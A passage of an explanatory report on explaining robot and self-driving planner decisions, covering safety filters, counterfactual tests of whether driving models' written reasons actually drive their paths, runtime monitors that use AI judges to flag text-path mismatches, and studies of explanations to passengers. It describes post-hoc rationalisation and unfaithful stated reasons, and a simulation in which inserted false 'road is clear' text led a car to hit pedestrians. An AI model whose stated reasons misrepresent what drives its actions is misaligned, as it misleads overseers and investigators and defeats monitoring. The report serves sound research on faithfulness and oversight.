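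Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter that avoids much of this problem by slowing or stopping the robot along its planned path. They also left speed out of the planner's inputs, so that moving slowly would not itself make the inputs unfamiliar. On three simulated tasks, the planner succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 4% of the time with a control barrier function that pushed the robot off its path. With the new filter, it succeeded 69% of the time when the robot had to avoid all contact with a moving object and 72% when gentle contact was allowed.

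Such a filter also makes the robot's behaviour easier to explain, because an override changes when the robot gets somewhere but not the route it takes. However, the filter cannot steer the robot around someone who stays in its path. If a delivery robot with this filter waits for five minutes behind someone talking on the phone, the explanation should include the company's decision to use a filter that can only slow or stop the robot.

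## Testing whether a planner's stated reasons drive its actions

Some planners write a reason for each action. A driving model might write "Slow down because a cyclist is ahead" and then output a path on which the car slows down. An investigator who reads that sentence in a log still has to check whether the car would have taken a different path if the sentence had been different.

### From a written reason to a path

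*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways driving models put their reasoning into words. Some models describe the scene and justify a manoeuvre. Others work through fixed stages, such as perception, prediction and planning, or criticise their first answer and revise it. Because generating text takes time, some models shorten it or produce it only for difficult scenes, so a log may contain no reason for a particular decision.

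Models also differ in how they get from the text to the path. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with symbols that stand for short movements. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, two open models from NVIDIA, write one sentence, and a separate path generator then uses what the network computed from the camera images and the sentence. ORION answers questions about the scene, and the network condenses the result into a list of numbers from which another component generates the path.

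All of these planners produce the path $a$ from the text $c$ and from other inputs $x$, such as the camera images and the car's recent motion. The text itself also comes from $x$:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x)$$

A cyclist in the images can therefore cause both the sentence about the cyclist and the braking, even if the sentence does not affect the braking. Training does not necessarily prevent this, because a network may be able to predict good paths directly from the images without using the text. Tang and colleagues call this risk post-hoc rationalisation.

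### Editing the reason

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, published a test for this in October 2026. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, change the text, keep everything else the same and measure how far the path moves. An engineer could follow their procedure like this:

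1. Run the planner on a recorded scene and save its text and its path.
2. Put the same text back in through the editing software, to check how the software itself affects the path.
3. Put in edited text, with the same images, recent motion and random numbers, and generate a new path.
4. Measure the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one.
5. Do the same with a harmless paraphrase, and subtract the distance it produces.
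6. Blank the cameras, measure how far the path moves, and express the result of step 5 as a share of that distance.

If $a_0$ is the original path, $a_T$ the path after an edit, $a_P$ the path after the paraphrase and $D$ the average distance between two paths, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,a_0)-D(a_P,a_0)$$

Suppose giving the planner a false reason moves its path by 0.9 metres, and paraphrasing the original reason moves it by 0.3 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for the difference of 0.6 metres. The paraphrase is needed because a network can react to a change in wording even when the meaning stays the same. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, the change in meaning has 20% of that effect. Comparing against the camera effect gives each model its own scale, since some models' paths shift more easily than others'.

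Manalu and colleagues used five edits. The examples here are invented, for a planner that wrote "Slow down because a cyclist is ahead":

| Edit | Text the planner receives instead |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Filler | A row of full stops of the same length |
| Swap | "Nudge left to pass the parked van", from another scene |
| False rewrite | "Speed up because the cyclist has turned off", written by a language model |
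| Negation | "The road is clear, so there is no need to slow down", from a template |

Deleting the stated reasons or replacing them with filler shows whether the planner depends on having text at all, while swapping them, rewriting them to be false or negating them shows whether it depends on what the text means.

### What happened with four models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. They also tested AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They left out OmniDrive because its path generator does not receive the written reasoning. An engineer can rule out the text as a cause of such a planner's actions by reading its design.

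These are the average effects of each edit, after subtracting the paraphrase effect, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | False rewrite | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
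| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to changed meaning. A false rewrite moved ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA was still somewhat sensitive to meaning, since false rewrites had 8% to 10% of the camera effect. In contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text made almost no difference, but all three changes of meaning moved its path by 14.5% to 19.5% of the camera effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to false rewrites.

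Whether 19.5% is a lot depends on the comparison. The false rewrites moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrases did, which could make a car stop on a crosswalk instead of before it. Blanking the cameras moved the end by 9.3 metres, but black images are so unlike the planner's training data that the resulting path may be close to meaningless. A good planner would not be expected to score 100%, because the edited text contradicts what the cameras show and the planner might reasonably give the cameras more weight.

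The measure also does not account for the direction of movement. If a false rewrite moved the path half a metre back and a paraphrase moved it half a metre forward, the measured effect would be zero. A large effect could also come from a movement unrelated to the new text, such as a swerve after the planner received a sentence about braking.

### Removing the object from the images

Editing the text of a stated reason does not reveal whether the object it names matters, so Manalu and colleagues removed the object from the camera images and ran the planner again to get a new reason and a new path. They located the object in every frame and camera view where it was visible, and used an image-editing model to fill in the background. The editing model also had to remove shadows and reflections, and they discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights.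 They created edited images for 157 objects named in Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

The new reasons never described the removed object as still present, but the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was first to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the stated plan was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

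If the path changes when the cyclist is removed, the cyclist influenced the path, but perhaps directly through the images rather than through the sentence. An engineer could separate these two influences by removing the cyclist while forcing the planner to keep its original text, so that any change in the path would have to come through the images. If removing the cyclist doesn't change the path, the cyclist may still have been a reason to stop. A car facing both a cyclist and a red light will stop even without the cyclist. The building-site robot likewise had two constraints active at once.

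### When the path goes the other way

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with the path that came with it. For every scene in which the text described a movement to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side of the car's starting direction. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. ORION's text described too few sideways movements to support a conclusion.

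This measure is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. It works for a turn at a junction, where the car ends up many metres to one side, but a nudge around an obstacle may move the car only a metre or two, which a bend in the road can mask. A car that follows its lane for a distance $s$ around a bend of radius $R$ ends up roughly $s^2/2R$ to the side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo-1.5's 6.4-second path is 64 metres long. On a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres, the car would end up 6.8 metres to the side without leaving its lane, far more than most nudges would move it.

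*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which the endpoint measure would wrongly find a contradiction between what Alpamayo-1.5 said it would do and the path it took. The model wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin, and the car moved about 1.5 metres to the left within its lane. Because the road curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right. The endpoint measure also fails when a car nudges around an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane before the path ends.

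In Alpamayo-1.5's results, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart, roughly as expected if most of the announced movements were small nudges and the endpoints mainly reflected bends in the road. For AutoVLA on DriveLM, the endpoints were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of the movements were turns at junctions. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as an input. An instruction to turn left can produce both the sentence and the turn, which will then agree even if the planner ignores the sentence.

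Some of the contradictions are real, though. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people compared Alpamayo-1.5's text with its paths, using the lane and the video, and found that 26 of 100 paths did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The study included all kinds of manoeuvre and excluded text that was already unreliable, so its figure cannot simply replace the 84 contradictions in 155 scenes. A fairer version of the endpoint test would measure the car's largest sideways movement relative to the centre of its lane.

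### Why another study found no influence

A month before the KAIST study, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model, finding that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had no measurable influence on its path.

Most of the benchmark consists of questions about causes. It labels an object in the scene as active if removing it would change what the car does, dormant if it could soon start to matter, and a distractor if it is visible but irrelevant. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked car. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy of the predicted paths.

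The finding about influence comes from a separate experiment on a single scene of a car accelerating through a green light. Chembu and colleagues replaced the text with five alternatives: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop for a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They then compared plots of the resulting paths. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed bunched together, even when the researchers blocked the camera images and the car's motion history. Another model, OpenREAD, produced paths that spread out once they blocked the images.

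A third study, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the disagreement. It tested Alpamayo-1.5 at Uber in the CARLA driving simulator. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing. On an empty road, different text changed the planned path in the direction the text implied. False text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the car drove for 5.9 seconds with the false text about a stopped car, it covered 20 metres less than normal.

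Nguyen and colleagues then placed actual obstacles in the simulation and inserted text claiming that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car. Without the inserted text, it stopped for every obstacle. The text evidently mattered most when the obstacle was hard to see. These effects may be larger than on a real road, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images and the simulated ones were unlike its training data.

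| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events | One recorded scene | Simulated roads |
| Inserted text | Edits of the model's own reason | Five alternative reasons | Hand-written reasons |
| Measurement | Metres moved, minus the paraphrase effect | Comparison of plotted paths | Change in distance travelled |
| Own text put back as a check | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
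| Influence on Alpamayo-1.5 | 14.5% to 19.5% of the camera effect | None visible | Clear on empty roads, none with a stopped car ahead |

The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different numbers of scenes. An average effect of 19.5% could include large effects in some scenes and none in others, so a test on a single scene could easily show nothing. Small movements are also hard to see on a plot. With the cameras working, a clearly visible green light may have outweighed the text, as the stopped car did in the simulator. The two recorded-data studies do agree that removing Alpamayo-1.5's text barely changes its path.

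The result with blocked cameras is harder to explain, because the inserted text was almost the only information left and it still had no effect. The text may never have reached the path generator. Putting the model's own text back would not reveal this fault, because the path would stay the same whether or not the text got through. The experimenter also needs at least one case in which inserted text changes the path. Both other studies have such cases, and their evidence that the text can influence Alpamayo-1.5 is stronger than the evidence from one scene that it cannot.

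### Training for faithful reasons

Developers might be able to train a planner to use the reasons it writes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which leads to better driving, from faithful reasoning. Functional reasoning may still be unfaithful, because a model could drive better due to the extra computation that writing gives it, even if the words have little to do with its decision.

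Researchers compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning to see whether its stated reasons and predicted paths improved together. The later version often predicted better paths even when its stated reasons were no better, and sometimes when they were worse.

They then trained a planner whose reasoning has three stages: a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$. In an ideally faithful planner, information would flow only through this chain:

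$$\text{observation}\rightarrow z_1\rightarrow z_2\rightarrow z_3\rightarrow \text{path}$$

Changing the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn, because the images would have no other route to the path. Testing this for every training example is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues reward consistency instead. They trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to estimate the probability $q$ that two stages fit together. It checks each link in the chain and also whether the path fits the justification, which makes five checks. The planner's main reward is

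$$-D(a,a^\star)+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i\log q_i$$

where $a^\star$ is the path an expert driver took and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of each check. The logarithm makes clear inconsistencies expensive: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, before weighting.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the planner's outputs passed all five checks. The rate was 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning. The planner's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly worse than the path-only version's 4.17 metres.

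In a harder test, an image model added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner responded correctly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five successes against three. Google's Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data, created the hazards and judged the results. People agreed with Gemini's labels in 87% to 95% of a small sample, but any systematic error in its judgement could still affect both the training and the score.

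Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for this kind of faithfulness but does not prove it. A planner can pass all five checks without using its stated reasons to compute its path. Training may make consistency less informative, because it rewards any text that fits the path, including text that only describes the path without influencing it. Finding out whether training gave the text more influence over the path would require running the editing test on the trained planner.

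The Alpamayo models offer some indirect evidence that training can help. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the agreement between Alpamayo-1.5's text and its actions, and this model responds to changes in meaning much more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. But they report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

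### Checking agreement while the car drives

A company could also continuously check the written reason against the planned path. If the text describes a stop but the path continues at full speed, at least one of them is wrong. In work first published in August 2026, Yu and colleagues built monitors for this and collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5.

Checking a planner's actions against its stated reasons is useful only if those reasons are sound. Two of the researchers judged whether each reason described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a car in the wrong lane. Reasons for keeping in lane were fairly reliable (61 of 75 passed), but reasons for changing lanes were poor (16 of 42). The monitors cannot judge whether a reason is sound, so Yu and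 colleagues tested them only on the 100 reasons that passed, including the 26 that the path did not carry out.

The simplest monitor matches phrases in the text to labels for the car's movement. The others ask an AI model to judge whether the text and path agree. Some judges receive only the path's coordinates, and others also receive the car's position relative to its lane:

| Monitor | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
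|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, coordinates only | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane position | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane position | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The judges all did better when given lane position, mainly because they stopped mistaking bends in the road for sideways manoeuvres. Their speed remains a problem because Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new path ten times a second. Of the AI judges with measured times, only Jev 1.14 could roughly keep up, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs.

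Even the best error rate, four false alarms in 74 (5.4%), would mean about one false alarm every two seconds if a company checked every path at ten paths a second. Ordinary driving may cause fewer, since Yu and colleagues chose varied scenes, and errors on consecutive paths are unlikely to be independent. Raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row increased the share of the Qwen judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it detected from 88% to 60%.

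Paths that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre were unsafe more often (7 of 26, or 27%) than paths that did (2 of 74, or 3%). When given lane position, every judge flagged all 7 unsafe mismatched paths. The best judge also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily. A monitor that checks for mismatches cannot reliably catch an unsafe path that matches its text. The error rates also exclude paths with unreliable text, and these accounted for 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150.

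### What a regulator can infer from a written reason

A logged sentence shows only that the planner produced it at that moment. Even if the sentence matches the planner's path, that is little evidence that it caused the path. A planner could compute its path from the images alone and then write a caption for it. The text and path would always agree, but changing the text would never change the path. Another planner might follow its text closely but with a delay, so a check at any one moment would often find a mismatch even though the text controls the car.

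Real models come close to both cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's text agreed with its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. They then inserted text that had accompanied braking, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and a single repeated word shortened it by 0.85 metres. The effect therefore did not depend on the text's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 47% close to crossing pedestrians, partly because it kept producing instructions to brake after the car had almost stopped. However, the meaning of inserted text did affect its path.

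A company that wants to claim that its planner's written reasons cause its actions should therefore supply results from the editing test for the software version on the road, with separate results for each type of manoeuvre. Those results would support a general claim about the planner, but to explain a particular crash, an investigator would have to rerun the recorded scene with edited text, several times if the planner uses random numbers. That requires a decision record that includes the text as well as the images and other inputs. Results for one version may not apply to the next, and NVIDIA has already released a successor to Alpamayo-1.5. The experiments described here also involved cars, so they provide little evidence about a sidewalk robot like the one that collided with Mark Chaney.

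A written reason also cannot explain an override, because the planner writes it before the safety filter checks the path.

A regulator who wants faithful reasons can require that the text control the path, but should also require a separate check of the path that does not use the text. The simulated collisions with pedestrians are a strong argument against relying on the first requirement alone. A planner that follows its text will follow a false statement that the road is clear, and a third of the reasons that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable.

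Before running the tests, a company can describe the log accurately by saying, "The planner wrote that it was slowing down for a cyclist. We have not tested whether that text affected the path." If the tests show that the text does affect the path, the company could say, "When we replaced the sentence about the cyclist with one about a clear road, the car did not slow down in 17 of 20 reruns. Paraphrasing the sentence made no difference."

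## Explaining decisions to passengers, bystanders and the public

The result of 20 reruns with an edited sentence is useful to an investigator, but not to a person standing in front of the car. In an invented example, a driverless taxi is travelling at 20 mph towards a man waiting at the kerb on a mobility scooter. When the taxi is 12 metres away, its prediction networks begin to disagree by more than their limit. The planner proposes to drive on, but the safety filter overrides it, and the taxi brakes hard and stops 4 metres from the man.

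When a self-driving taxi stops suddenly, a bystander may have a second or two to decide whether to move. He needs to know what the taxi will do next and can learn the reason later. The passenger, who was looking at her phone when the seat belt caught her, is frightened and wants to know what happened. Months later, people in the neighbourhood want to know whether the company's taxis are safe, and they can learn almost nothing about that from an explanation of one stop.

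### Signals for someone with two seconds

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared ways for a robot to signal its next move. They showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in situations such as turning or meeting someone at a crosswalk. After each video, viewers chose what the robot would do next from six options:

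| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time, so viewers who saw no signal did no better than chance. The figures for speech and text probably overstate how well they would work on a real street. The text might read "TURNING LEFT" when one of the options was "Turn Left", so the test partly measured whether people could read a sign. The researchers had also enlarged the sign in the videos. Cohen and colleagues point out that noise, viewing angle and language would make words less effective there. Adding a second signal to speech, text or lights did not improve accuracy.

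A display on the outside of a vehicle can also increase people's trust in it. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. Their average trust was 3.72 with a display and 2.97 without one, and they found the vehicle easier to understand with the display. The extra trust is useful only if the display is accurate, since a pedestrian who relies on a false signal may step in front of a moving car.

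A display that takes its message from the planner can give a false signal, because the safety filter can override the planner. In the invented case, such a display would have shown that the taxi was driving on while the filter was braking. The message should be based on the action the vehicle executes. It should also describe only the taxi's own behaviour. "Waiting" is safer than "You can cross" because the taxi does not control the car in the next lane.

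### Movement that needs little explanation

People read intentions into a robot's movement whether or not anyone designed it to convey them. Mark Chaney thought the delivery robot in West Hollywood was getting in his way on purpose. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to understand a robot mainly from its motion, with lights and words as a supplement.

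They distinguish two properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect from a robot whose goal they know. It is legible if it reveals the goal to people who don't know it. They measure legibility at time $\tau$ as

$$\ell(\tau)=p_H\big(g^*\mid \xi_{[0,\tau]},\,s\big)$$

where $g^*$ is the robot's actual goal, $\xi_{[0,\tau]}$ is its motion so far, $s$ is the situation, and $p_H$ is the probability that an observer would assign. Suppose a pedestrian initially thinks a robot is equally likely to yield or to go first. She would expect a slight slowdown from 60% of robots that are about to yield and 40% of those that are about to go first, so seeing one raises her probability that the robot will yield to only 0.6. If she would expect an early, obvious slowdown from 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, seeing one raises it to 0.9. To score a whole movement, Pagliarani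 and colleagues average this probability over time and give the early moments more weight.

The two properties can conflict. A robot that swings far to the left makes it obvious which side it will pass on, but the swing may startle people. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it. In the experiment with Spot, more than half the predictions based on body movement alone were wrong, although Cohen and colleagues had not optimised the movements for legibility. A legible stop would still have helped the man on the scooter, who could have seen the taxi slowing well before he could read a sign.

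A safety filter affects how readable a vehicle's movement is, because it can take over abruptly or make small corrections earlier. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at Princeton with 83 people driving in a realistic car-racing simulator. One filter took full control only when the car was about to become impossible to keep safe. The other used a control barrier function to find the safe action closest to what the driver was doing. Each filter group had 29 people, and a group with no filter had 25. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five minutes without help.

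Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The difference in collisions was not significant, and neither was the difference in safety between the two filters. But drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the abrupt one, found the driving smoother and were more satisfied. The smooth filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but it changed the driver's controls less, by an average of 0.184 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.305 for the abrupt filter.

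We can learn little about explanations from this experiment, because both filters displayed the same kind of arrows. The arrows showed how far the filter had changed the steering, throttle or brakes, and in which direction, but not why. To measure the effect of giving a reason, researchers would have to give it to some drivers and withhold it from others using the same filter. The participants were also driving, so they knew what they had intended to do before the filter changed it, whereas a pedestrian doesn't know what action the planner has selected.

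Smooth interventions may reduce the need for explanations. If the taxi had begun to slow gently 30 metres from the man, the passenger might not have looked up. Smooth interventions could also hide a problem, since nobody asks about a correction they did not notice. Engineers therefore need to log gentle corrections too.

### When to speak, and how much to say

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested whether a driverless car should tell passengers about everything it does. They put 41 people, aged 19 to 30, in the passenger seat of a simulated car in virtual reality. On some rides, the car played a message as soon as each event began. On the others, it spoke immediately only about an approaching emergency vehicle. It waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and didn't mention a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a mild slowdown at all.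 Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Message at every event | Selective messages | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 | −1.07 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 | 0.38 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 | −1.17 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two policies divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. By this measure, the selective policy reduced interruptions about as much as it reduced usefulness. Usefulness fell significantly only for the three events the car did not mention; delaying a message did not make it significantly less useful. For the pedestrian crossing, usefulness dropped from 4.71 to 2.39, even though passengers were watching the road and could see the pedestrian.

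One passenger wanted to hear about events such as the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". People who already distrusted automated vehicles liked the selective policy less, so a company could let nervous passengers ask for more messages. None of the six events was a sudden hard stop, but the results suggest that passengers should get a short message immediately after one and the details a little later.

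The length of the later explanation matters too. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software that chooses actions based on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, a robot fetches its own staff card so it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six items, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the software drops everything the two options have in common, which leaves two items, that the robot had its own card and that it prefers using it.

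Winikoff gave 104 people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, along with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation. Trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

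Contrastive explanations can also answer the wrong question. In one pancake scenario, the explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by tossing, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never considered tossing. Similarly, if the taxi's passenger is wondering why it braked so hard, explaining why it did not drive on would not answer their question.

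People may not prefer the explanations that help them most. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an earlier study in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but were safer when they also heard how.

### Trust, understanding and prediction

Researchers often measure trust because a questionnaire can do it in a minute. An explanation may increase trust without helping anyone predict what the robot will do, and it may also do the reverse:

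| Study | Trust | Understanding | Ability to predict the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | No significant difference between signals | Not measured | Rose from 14% to 88% with text |
| Hamid and colleagues | No difference between policies | Not measured | Not measured |
| Winikoff | Higher with contrastive than full explanations, but no gain over none | Self-rated, higher with contrastive explanations in one of six scenarios | Not measured |
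| Oh and colleagues | Higher with the smooth filter than with none | Self-rated, no significant difference reported | Self-rated only |

People's ratings of their own understanding are a weak substitute for a test. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations of charts about an AI system's decisions. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points. Multiplying the two steps in the researchers' statistical model suggests that about 0.24 points of the gain in trust came through the feeling of understanding. If people were wrong to feel they understood more, most of the added trust was unjustified, and ratings alone cannot show whether they were wrong. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) similarly found a strong correlation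 between trust in a robot and satisfaction with its explanations, but that satisfaction may be unrelated to how much people had learned from them.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) reports a study of 1,250 people, using algorithms other than robot planners. Participants who had worked out an algorithm's exact aim predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. But only 11% of participants had a fully or mostly correct idea of the aim, and nearly all of that 11% were working with algorithms designed around concepts that people could easily recognise. For robots, this suggests that a simple, consistent rule such as "always stops for people at a crosswalk" may help the public more than a detailed account of a complicated planner.

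People sometimes want a say in what a robot does more than they want an explanation. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) studied conflicts between a person and a robot over how to do a task. Trust was higher when people had more control, but the robot's explanations had no significant effect. Giving the taxi's passenger a button to request a stop might therefore be more reassuring than explaining the filter further.

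### Empty and wrong explanations

A text can increase trust merely by looking like an explanation. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, explanations that contained no information, or no explanations. People trusted the app about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. An equivalent for a driverless taxi would be "The vehicle stopped for safety reasons."

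*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect using language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a well-written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they increased the models' stated confidence, as did text without useful content. When the input was out of distribution, explanations made the models less likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable. People might react differently, but the result is a warning for cases like that of the taxi, which stopped because the situation was unfamiliar.

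People can also trust explanations that are wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Those who spotted more errors reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.45), but many who missed them reported high trust. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people, errors in a car's explanations lowered ratings of its driving ability, even though the car drove identically with and without them.

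Companies have a reason to keep explanations vague, because vague wording can hide mistakes that make passengers anxious. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) took 39 people on three simulated rides of about four minutes each. The car drove safely on all three. On one ride, the explanations were specific and one of the 22 contained a mistake, such as calling a car a van. On another, 12 of 24 were wrong. On the third, the car used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes. Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 2.79 with few visible errors, 3.93 with many and 2.81 with vague explanations.

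Omeiza and colleagues chose errors that made no difference to the driving. On a real road such errors can matter, as they did in the Tempe crash. A passenger probably doesn't need to hear about every such mistake, and an explanation like "Stopping for someone at the kerb" is vague but true. The decision record still has to include the specific explanation so that engineers can find the errors.

A company that wants to know whether its explanations mislead people should test them on wrong decisions as well as right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does this by having each participant judge four correct and four incorrect answers from an AI system. If an explanation makes people more likely to accept both kinds of answer, it is persuasive but does not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

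### Showing uncertainty

Several experiments have tested ways to show a vehicle's uncertainty without numbers. Omeiza and colleagues describe earlier work in which a heartbeat animation with several levels helped people operating an automated vehicle adjust their trust and become more aware of the situation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased awareness and trust in another study. It also mentions an experiment in which displaying the car's own planned path increased trust, while displaying the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. The added effort is a reason for caution about Strawn and Sokol's idea of showing pedestrians a filter's error bounds, since the bounds surround those predicted paths.

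These studies concern trust, attention and effort, so they don't show whether people understand a displayed probability or error bound, and there is good reason to doubt that people do. If the robot in the plaza example displayed "95%" to reflect its 5% tolerance for forecast errors, people could easily take it to mean a 5% chance of being hit, or that the robot is 95% sure it has seen them.

Stating the number as a frequency makes it clearer what the number counts: "In up to 50 of every 1,000 crossings, someone may move further from the predicted position than the robot allows for." A company could test this wording by asking readers how many of the 1,000 crossings would end in a collision. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the statement. If most people answer 50, the company should not display the number.

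A person in front of the robot usually needs to know what the robot will do because it is uncertain. The man on the scooter can act on "Waiting", but not on a disagreement score of 1.2.

### What a public report can add

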